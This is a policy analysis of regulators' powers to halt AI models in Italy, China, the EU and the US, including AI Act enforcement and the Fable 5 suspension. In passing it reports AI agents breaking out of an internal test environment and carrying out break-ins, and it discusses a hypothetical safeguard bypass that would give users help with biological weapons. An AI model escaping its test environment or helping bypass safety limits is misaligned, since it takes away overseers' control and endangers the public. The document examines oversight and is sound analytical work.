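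The judgment limits the Garante's power to punish OpenAI, but the Garante could probably still issue an urgent order like the one in 2023. Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority concerned to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another authority is the lead authority. The Garante would have to justify the urgency, and the order would apply only in Italy and last no more than three months.

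### DeepSeek, two days after the first question

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot attracted millions of downloads within days. Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, complained about it to the Garante. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, for what purpose, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them twenty days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

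The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante found that the app was gone from the stores but that registered users could still log in through the website. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy and ordered the companies that day to stop processing the data of people there.

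The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* lists the violations by the companies behind DeepSeek. Their reply had not addressed the main questions. Their privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. They stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and they had not appointed a representative in the EU. Because DeepSeek had no European establishment, no lead authority elsewhere could take over the case.

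The order described the limitation as "definitive", although the Garante had only just opened its inquiry. It set no end date and no conditions for a return, and it is unclear how the inquiry ended. The Garante could bargain with OpenAI because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, but it had much less to offer DeepSeek, which claimed to have no interest in Italy.

DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, and the order could not affect copies that other people were already running. This hardly mattered to the Garante, because someone in Italy running a copy on their own computer would send no data to China. If the Garante had been worried about weapons instead, those copies would have been the main problem.

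### How people got round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, treated the ChatGPT block as a natural experiment. They collected data on the public activity of about 8,200 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 of them were in Italy, and the rest were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available. The study measured how activity changed between the Monday and Tuesday before the block and the Monday and Tuesday after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in all three countries. It assumes that, without the block, activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in Austria and France.

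The paper's main result is that Italian programmers became less likely to publish a "release", a finished version of a program that others can download, for two working days and then recovered. The chance that a programmer would publish one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4 per cent. The paper describes this as a fall in output of around 50 per cent, which is too broad because releases are only one measure of output. Total activity and two broader measures of coding work showed no significant change. The effect appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine-tenths.

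A later study of the same block, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent, which seems more plausible for a tool that was only four months old. A suspension would probably reduce productivity more now that many companies have built models into their daily work.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. OpenAI had blocked them by location, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from the other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, searches were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point scale, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week.

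Kreitmeir and Raschky think that programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then worked as before. The timing is consistent with this, but their data do not show which programmers used a VPN. Some may have switched to another tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

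Although people could easily evade the block on ChatGPT, it still largely served the Garante's aims because it protected the data of everyone who stopped using ChatGPT for the month. Evasion would matter much more if the aim were to keep a dangerous model from a few determined people. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would be unlikely to give up because they had to install a VPN, so a block in one country would inconvenience ordinary users without keeping the most dangerous ones from getting access.

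### If the tester went to the Garante

Suppose the outside tester in the hypothetical case takes the disputed report to the Garante three days before the release. The Garante could act in time, since it stopped DeepSeek two days after first questioning it, and its president can sign an order alone. But a bypass that lets users get help with biological weapons is not in itself a breach of data protection law. The European Commission has a separate power over a model's risks under the EU's AI Act, but the Garante could not use it.

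The Garante might still find a privacy ground for an order. Its objections to ChatGPT's training data could apply to almost any large language model, and many developers' privacy notices have gaps. But critics could call such a ground a pretext. A foreign developer could also argue that before the release it was not yet offering the new model to anyone in Italy. If the developer had an establishment in Ireland, the Garante would have to rely on its emergency power, under which orders last three months at most.

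Even a valid order would block the model only for users in Italy, and it would give the developer no legal reason to repair the safeguards. The developer could rewrite its privacy notice, add an age screen and restore access without fixing the bypass.

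## China's power to refuse or suspend an AI service

China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), normally acts before a chatbot reaches the public, whereas Italy's regulator intervened only after ChatGPT and DeepSeek had Italian users. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to test it, submit the results and obtain a filing number first. This is close to pre-release approval, and officials can still order the company to suspend the service later. The government designed both powers mainly to control what chatbots tell people.

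### How a service gets its number

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. They cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The quoted wording is from the unofficial translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

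An earlier draft would have required an assessment for every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording looks narrower, but the Measures do not define it, and almost any popular chatbot could influence public opinion. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that the same wording appears in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which select what people see in news feeds and short-video apps. The government regulated online media this way before it applied the approach to AI.

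A company that builds, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing, whereas an application that just calls a filed model needs only a local registration. Sabio warns foreign companies in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the full procedure can affect a product's design, hosting and launch date. His firm helps companies enter the Chinese market, so it has an interest in making the process sound difficult. Still, the CAC does treat a missing filing as a violation, and its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI began with unfiled models.

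Companies apply through their local cyberspace office, and the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing. The app must then display the model's name and number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Neither the filing count nor the registration count equals the number of Chinese models or AI companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

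The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October. At that rate, officials probably rely heavily on the companies' own test results, even though local offices share the work.

### What the assessment tests

TC260, a national standards committee, set out the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers, the company's safety measures and the security of the hardware and software supply chain. The company can run it itself or hire someone else to do it.

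To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

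The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to the possible use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons, and to models that might deceive people or copy themselves. But it set no test or pass mark for these dangers, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model would help someone grow a dangerous virus. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced the document, and Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* lists the standard among the requirements AI companies must now meet.

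### The power to suspend

Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses to make them, or if "the circumstances are serious", regulators order it to suspend the service.

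The Measures do not define "serious" circumstances. They set no minimum level of harm, no standard of proof, no limit on how long a suspension lasts and no conditions for lifting it. Several departments can use the power, including the CAC, the police and the broadcasting regulator. Article 19 also lets regulators demand information about a model's training data and algorithms. Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

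The Measures also do not create an appeal process. A company could ask for administrative reconsideration or go to court under China's general administrative law, but the order would normally remain in force in the meantime. If it sued, the company would be opposing officials whose cooperation it needed for its next filing.

China's legislature strengthened these powers by amending the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates the changes. Under the new Article 69, a company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if the consequences are especially severe. Authorities may also suspend its business, close its website or application, or revoke its licence. The maximum fine is less than a tenth of Italy's fine against OpenAI, so closure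 is a much greater threat to a large company. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and improving safety supervision but creates no separate power to stop a model.

### Rules for artificial companions

More specific rules took effect on 15 July 2026 for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. They exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* identifies emotional dependency as the rules' main target, regardless of what the chatbot says.

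A company must submit a safety assessment when it launches an AI companion or emotional interaction service, when it changes the service significantly, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A possible risk to national security or the public interest also triggers an assessment, and officials can demand one at any time. The provincial cyberspace office reviews the reports every year. If a company has not carried out a proper assessment, the office must order a new one and can inspect the company's premises, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

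China's interim rules on human-like interactive AI services provide several ways to halt a service, according to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A company must restrict or stop its own service if it discovers a major safety risk. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse or remove one that breaks the rules. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can suspend new registrations or related services, and can order the company to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The accompanying fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, even when someone's life or health has been harmed.

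Making app stores responsible lets the government keep most people from installing an app without having to find every copy. But a company has a duty to stop only if it discovers the risk, so a company that tests less is less likely to have to stop.

### A summons and a mass withdrawal

Chinese regulators often start with a meeting, called a *yuetan*, at which officials tell a company's representatives what to correct. Both sides know that tougher measures are available. In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content. The reported action was a summons, not a suspension. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* cites the case as an example of a wider pattern in which local penalties mostly concern content and missing filings.

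The government also runs campaigns against many products at once. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents under the local office's guidance. The first phase of a national campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals probably include many small applications, so they are weak evidence of how officials would treat a leading developer's new model.

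The companion rules led companies to withdraw features before anyone enforced them. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reported that on 4 July 2026, users of ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular AI assistants, learned that they would lose the characters they had created. Alibaba planned to switch off Qwen's human-like agents on 10 July and its other custom agents on 15 July. ByteDance chose 15 July for all of Doubao's custom agents and gave users until 15 October to read their old conversations, after which nobody could recover the data, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026).

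No regulator is known to have ordered these withdrawals. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reported that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. The features they removed included named tutors and other assistants that the rules may well have allowed. When the penalty is losing the service, a vague rule can therefore stop more than regulators intended, because companies also avoid things that might be allowed. Some of the loss was temporary, since some companies moved their agents to separate apps where they could deal with the new requirements together. One of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October offered human-like interaction.

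### Weapons, published weights and internal use

The list of prohibited content in the Interim Measures begins with subversion, threats to national security and damage to the country's image. It also includes terrorism and violence, so officials could probably treat instructions for a biological weapon as illegal content. The rules can therefore cover some catastrophic misuse, even though the 2024 assessment did not measure a model's ability to assist with such misuse.

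Incident reporting follows similar priorities. A guide TC260 published in September 2025 sorts safety incidents into four grades. A company should report immediately if serious violations of socialist values or large data leaks occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or may harm society. The last condition is broad enough to cover a model that helped one person make a weapon. The first two would suit a chatbot that kept giving forbidden political answers, but would be poorly suited to a danger that needs only one capable user.

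The Interim Measures do not mention open weights. They regulate people who use AI to provide a service, and it is unclear whether publishing weights counts. A company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot in China does need a filing, so the authorities can control that chatbot, but not other copies of the weights. Some services with filings run on the user's own phone, so the company may not be able to switch off every copy after a suspension.

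Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, its filing duties would not have helped prevent the escape. The authorities could still punish a resulting attack under other laws. Separate rules from March 2026 require ethics reviews of some AI work, with expert review for certain high-risk activities. The draft list for expert review included research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, so these rules may apply to some models before release, but an ethics review is much weaker than a regulator's power to halt a training run.

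China could add a test for biological weapons or a duty to report dangerous internal models without creating a new regulator. The companion rules similarly added a new assessment to the existing procedures. In July 2026, the government's planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law.

### Decisions that nobody outside can check

The CAC's notices list the services that have completed a filing. They do not show how many applications the agency refused, how many companies gave up, how long the others waited or what they had to change. Local offices announce some cases, such as the one against Zhumengdao, but seldom publish the full evidence or reasoning.

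This makes the regime hard to judge. The CAC may have quietly held back dangerous models, or it may have delayed harmless ones because they gave awkward answers about politics. The count of 1,245 filings is compatible with both. It does show that companies can launch AI services in large numbers under compulsory clearance, but not how many more they would have launched without it.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published its objections to ChatGPT and its conditions for the service's return, so outsiders could compare OpenAI's changes with those objections. Without similar records from China, other governments can learn from the text of its rules but can't tell how well officials apply them.

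### The disputed bypass in China

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case wants to release its model through a Chinese chatbot in three days. If the chatbot is new and has no filing, the CAC can withhold the filing number while officials look into the tester's report. The Interim Measures set no deadline for answering the developer.

The law is less clear when a developer that already has a filing adds a more capable model. The Measures require companies to update their filings but do not specify which changes must wait for clearance. Officials could still summon the developer, demand its test results and press it to delay. They could justify a formal suspension more easily after release, once the chatbot had produced illegal content, but before then they might argue that the security assessment was inadequate.

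Either way, officials would not need to prove that the bypass made a catastrophe likely, and the developer would have little chance of getting a court to intervene within three days. That would be useful if the tester were right, but officials could use the same powers, with as little explanation, against a safe model that answered a political question too freely. The developer might also not need a filing if it published the model's weights on the third day without offering a chatbot.

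## The European Commission's powers over a single model provider

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of frontier models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can investigate a developer and ask it to change or withdraw a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A developer does not have to wait for a filing number before releasing a model in the EU, as it might in China. The Commission acts through its AI Office for the whole EU, which avoids the kind of dispute between national authorities that led a Rome court to annul Italy's fine against OpenAI.

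The Act calls a developer a "provider". Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

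### Alerts, questions and tests

A case can begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This is a low standard of proof, which seems right because an alert does not restrict the developer. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, a committee of representatives from the member states, and may investigate. It can also investigate without an alert.

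Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so in an emergency the Commission could ask for an answer within a day or two.

If a provider's answers to an information request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without sending a request first.

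Under its procedural rules, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the Commission can demand that its testers get access to the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model and anything else that the provider's own employees can use. It may also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, because a provider that learned which questions they ask could train the model to pass. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, can test a model only if the developer agrees.

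### What "request" means

The power to stop a release is in Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"; or
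- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

A request from the Commission is in practice an order, because Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

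The Commission has limited means of making a defiant company obey its orders. Its officials can't switch off the developer's servers, and the AI Act provides no prison sentence for an executive who refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in EU law usually build up for each day of disobedience, but it sets no rate for them and doesn't clearly authorise them. A rich developer might therefore decide that an early release was worth the fine, though it would also have to consider its European customers' reaction.

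### A breach of duties or a dangerous model

The Commission's power to request mitigation depends on what an evaluation found, not on whether the developer was at fault. It therefore covers a developer that might document everything and run every required test but still produce a model that helps people make biological weapons. A developer can also break the rules without building anything dangerous, for example by failing to publish a summary of its training data.

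The Act does not define a "serious and substantiated concern". The standard must require more than the suspicion that justifies an alert, but it can hardly require proof that a catastrophe will happen. The concern must also come from the Commission's own evaluation, so an outside tester's report is not enough by itself.

The Commission's power to request compliance measures covers only Articles 53 and 54, and oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for neglecting those duties, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request specific repairs to the safeguards.

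Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate", and sets no further condition for this power. Read literally, that wording would allow the Commission to request withdrawal over missing paperwork. A court would probably reject such a request as disproportionate, since EU law requires an authority to choose the mildest measure that works. Article 93 also sets no time limit on a withdrawal and no conditions for the model's return, so the Commission would have to write both into its request.

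Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, a law mainly about physical products. An authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

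### Turning a promise into a legal duty

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If, during the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Promises a developer made under the White House accord or at Seoul become binding in this way only if the developer offers them again in the dialogue.

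This arrangement could suit both sides. The developer avoids a longer case, and the Commission gets repairs without having to win an argument about how dangerous the model is. But Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to evaluate the model before accepting an offer, so it could settle for repairs that don't work. The procedural rules partly address this by allowing the Commission to reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

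The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

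In enforcement, the code serves mainly as a standard for judging compliance. A company that follows it can point to it when the AI Office asks how the company complies, although Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show another way that it meets them.

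### Before release and inside the company

It is unclear whether any of these powers apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The words "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" also suggest that the powers concern models customers already have or are about to get. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. The recital also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

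There are also good arguments for earlier supervision. Providers have to notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that the Commission's interest in a model begins before its release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

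The Commission's case for restricting a model is strongest when the model is finished and due for release in Europe, because restricting its "making available" can reasonably include preventing it. The case is much weaker for a model that the developer never intends to sell. If a company used such a model only to trade on financial markets, the Commission would probably have nothing to withdraw. But if a company sells a model in Europe and also uses it internally, the duties to reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents already apply to that model.

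### An emergency power in the small print

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 allows the Commission to order interim measures against general-purpose models, which the AI Act itself does not provide for. The Commission may order these measures before it opens formal proceedings, and they can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation points to a breach.

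This is the clearest basis in EU law for stopping a frontier model before its release, but it may be vulnerable in court. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that could end in a fine. A developer could argue that a power to ban a product goes far beyond a detailed arrangement, and that only the EU's legislature could create it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, and that the new rule only sets out how to do so urgently.

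The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, makes the developer's argument more plausible. Article 24 expressly provides for interim measures and sets two limits that the AI rules lack: the Commission can use the measures only after it has opened proceedings, and only for a specified period, which it may renew.

Penalties are another weak point because Article 101 does not include disobeying an interim order in the conduct that the Commission can fine. The Commission would have to treat the order as a measure under Article 93 or fine the developer for the underlying breach.

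The emergency power is also narrower than the ordinary one because it requires a breach. The Commission can ask a developer that has complied with the law to reduce a danger, but only after an evaluation. To act sooner, it has to accuse the developer of breaking the law. This may not matter much in a serious case, since a developer that ignores good evidence of a biological danger is probably neglecting its duty to reduce systemic risk.

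### Months for a decision, years for a judgment

The Act sets no deadline for the whole sequence. The Commission has to allow time for answers, consult the Board before an evaluation, get access to the model, test it and normally hear the provider before requesting a measure. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The draft rules had allowed only 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The provider can also see the Commission's file once it has the findings, with protection for other companies' secrets.

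A recent competition case suggests how quickly the Commission acts when it considers a matter urgent. It opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025 over rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, and sent formal objections in February 2026. It ordered interim measures on 9 June, about six months after opening the investigation, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. The two previous times the Commission used such measures were in 2019 and 2001, and a court suspended the 2001 order, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force*. The AI rules don't require formal objections before an interim order, so the Commission could act much faster under them, though its officials have little practice in acting within days.

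A developer can challenge a Commission measure in the EU's courts, but the measure normally stays in force in the meantime. A judge can suspend it in exceptional cases. The General Court takes about 16 to 20 months on average to decide a case, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Practicalities pitfalls of interim measures by EU courts* (2023). By then the model would probably be obsolete, so the application to suspend the measure would matter much more to the developer than the final judgment. The courts have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

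The Commission's full enforcement powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The first four months

In a note on its new powers, the European Commission called technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use those powers if dialogue is not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. One official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

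The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on copyright and training data summaries, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

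Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because he represents providers in dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday. He also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the Act, which covers AI systems rather than models, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others, and a provider of a general-purpose model has to supply what the Commission asks for.

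In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered after the break-ins were insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the questions closely matches the August set on security, so these may be the same requests. Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. Because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, the case may settle how far the Commission can look into a developer's internal work.

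These requests are the only known enforcement up to early December 2026. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law or delay a release. The Commission has not yet shown publicly that it would use Article 93.

### Too slow or too heavy

Safety advocates worry mostly about delay. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to examine biological risks and loss of control before a disaster happened.

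Touzet's reason was partly practical, since she counted only about 35 people working on enforcement. A Commission official replied that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has also proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. These figures are broadly consistent with Touzet's. The safety team can help test models, but a contested withdrawal would need lawyers and investigators, and the small group that does this work also handles more than 30 companies' copyright policies.

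Businesses disagree about how far the Commission should go. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had answered the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". The Commission's officials said they intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and by October Virkkunen was insisting that the Commission had been "loud and clear" about human control of AI. Meta, by contrast, objected to the code as excessive regulation, and the American government also complains that the EU goes too far. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

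That threat could affect a decision about a frontier model, because most leading developers are American. The Commission can resist such pressure better than a single national regulator, but it also negotiates trade for the member states. An official who wanted to withdraw an American model would have to persuade colleagues worried about tariffs. A published alert from the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts would make it harder for the Commission to drop a case quietly and for critics to call the case protectionism, but the Act does not require the panel to publish its alerts.

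### Three days to act in Brussels

In the hypothetical case, the outside tester could send the report to the AI Office through the complaints tool the Commission launched in the summer. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also mentions a tool for whistleblowers. The tester could also approach members of the scientific panel, and a credible report of a bypass should meet the panel's "reason to suspect" standard.

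On the first day, the AI Office could call the developer and request its test results by the next morning. If the developer has signed the code of practice, it should already be preparing a safety report on the model. A full evaluation would almost certainly take more than three days, so the Commission could not yet rely on a "serious and substantiated concern" to request repairs. The developer might still agree to wait a week and fix the bypass, and if it offered to make repairs, the Commission could make that offer binding.

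If the developer refused, the Commission could issue an interim order against the release. It would have to argue that releasing the model despite the report was a prima facie breach of the duty to reduce systemic risk. The developer would reply that the bypass was narrow, that it had already assessed the risk, and that the Act did not yet apply to an unreleased model. The developer could ask the General Court to suspend the order but would have to keep the model off the European market while it waited for a ruling.

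The order would not stop a release in the United States. If the developer also went ahead in Europe, the Commission's main remedy would be a fine, which it could impose only after giving the developer at least 21 days to respond.

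## The United States order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, off the market in a single evening. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. No statute gave the department the power to suspend a dangerous model, so it used export-control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. The department lifted the order on 30 June without publishing its evidence, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

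### An informal veto and a voluntary scheme

The White House had already overruled Anthropic once that spring. In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. These included operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relied on an unnamed official's comments to Bloomberg.

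Besides their security concerns, officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A shortage of computing power might justify rationing a model, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, thought this refusal did little harm but worried about the precedent, because informal decisions favour companies with good connections.

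The administration then tried to set up a more regular process. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the three agencies would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By 1 August they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before a release and could give officials up to 30 days' access to a model.

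Trump's order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the scheme as voluntary only "in form", since it creates a pre-release review that the government manages. The scheme is also narrow, since a cyber test would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test is classified, so outsiders could not check whether the threshold was sensible. Commerce acted against Fable 5 seven weeks before the deadline for the framework.

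### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to selected Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The claim that the government approved the release comes from one unnamed person close to Anthropic, who spoke to Reuters and has an obvious interest in the dispute.

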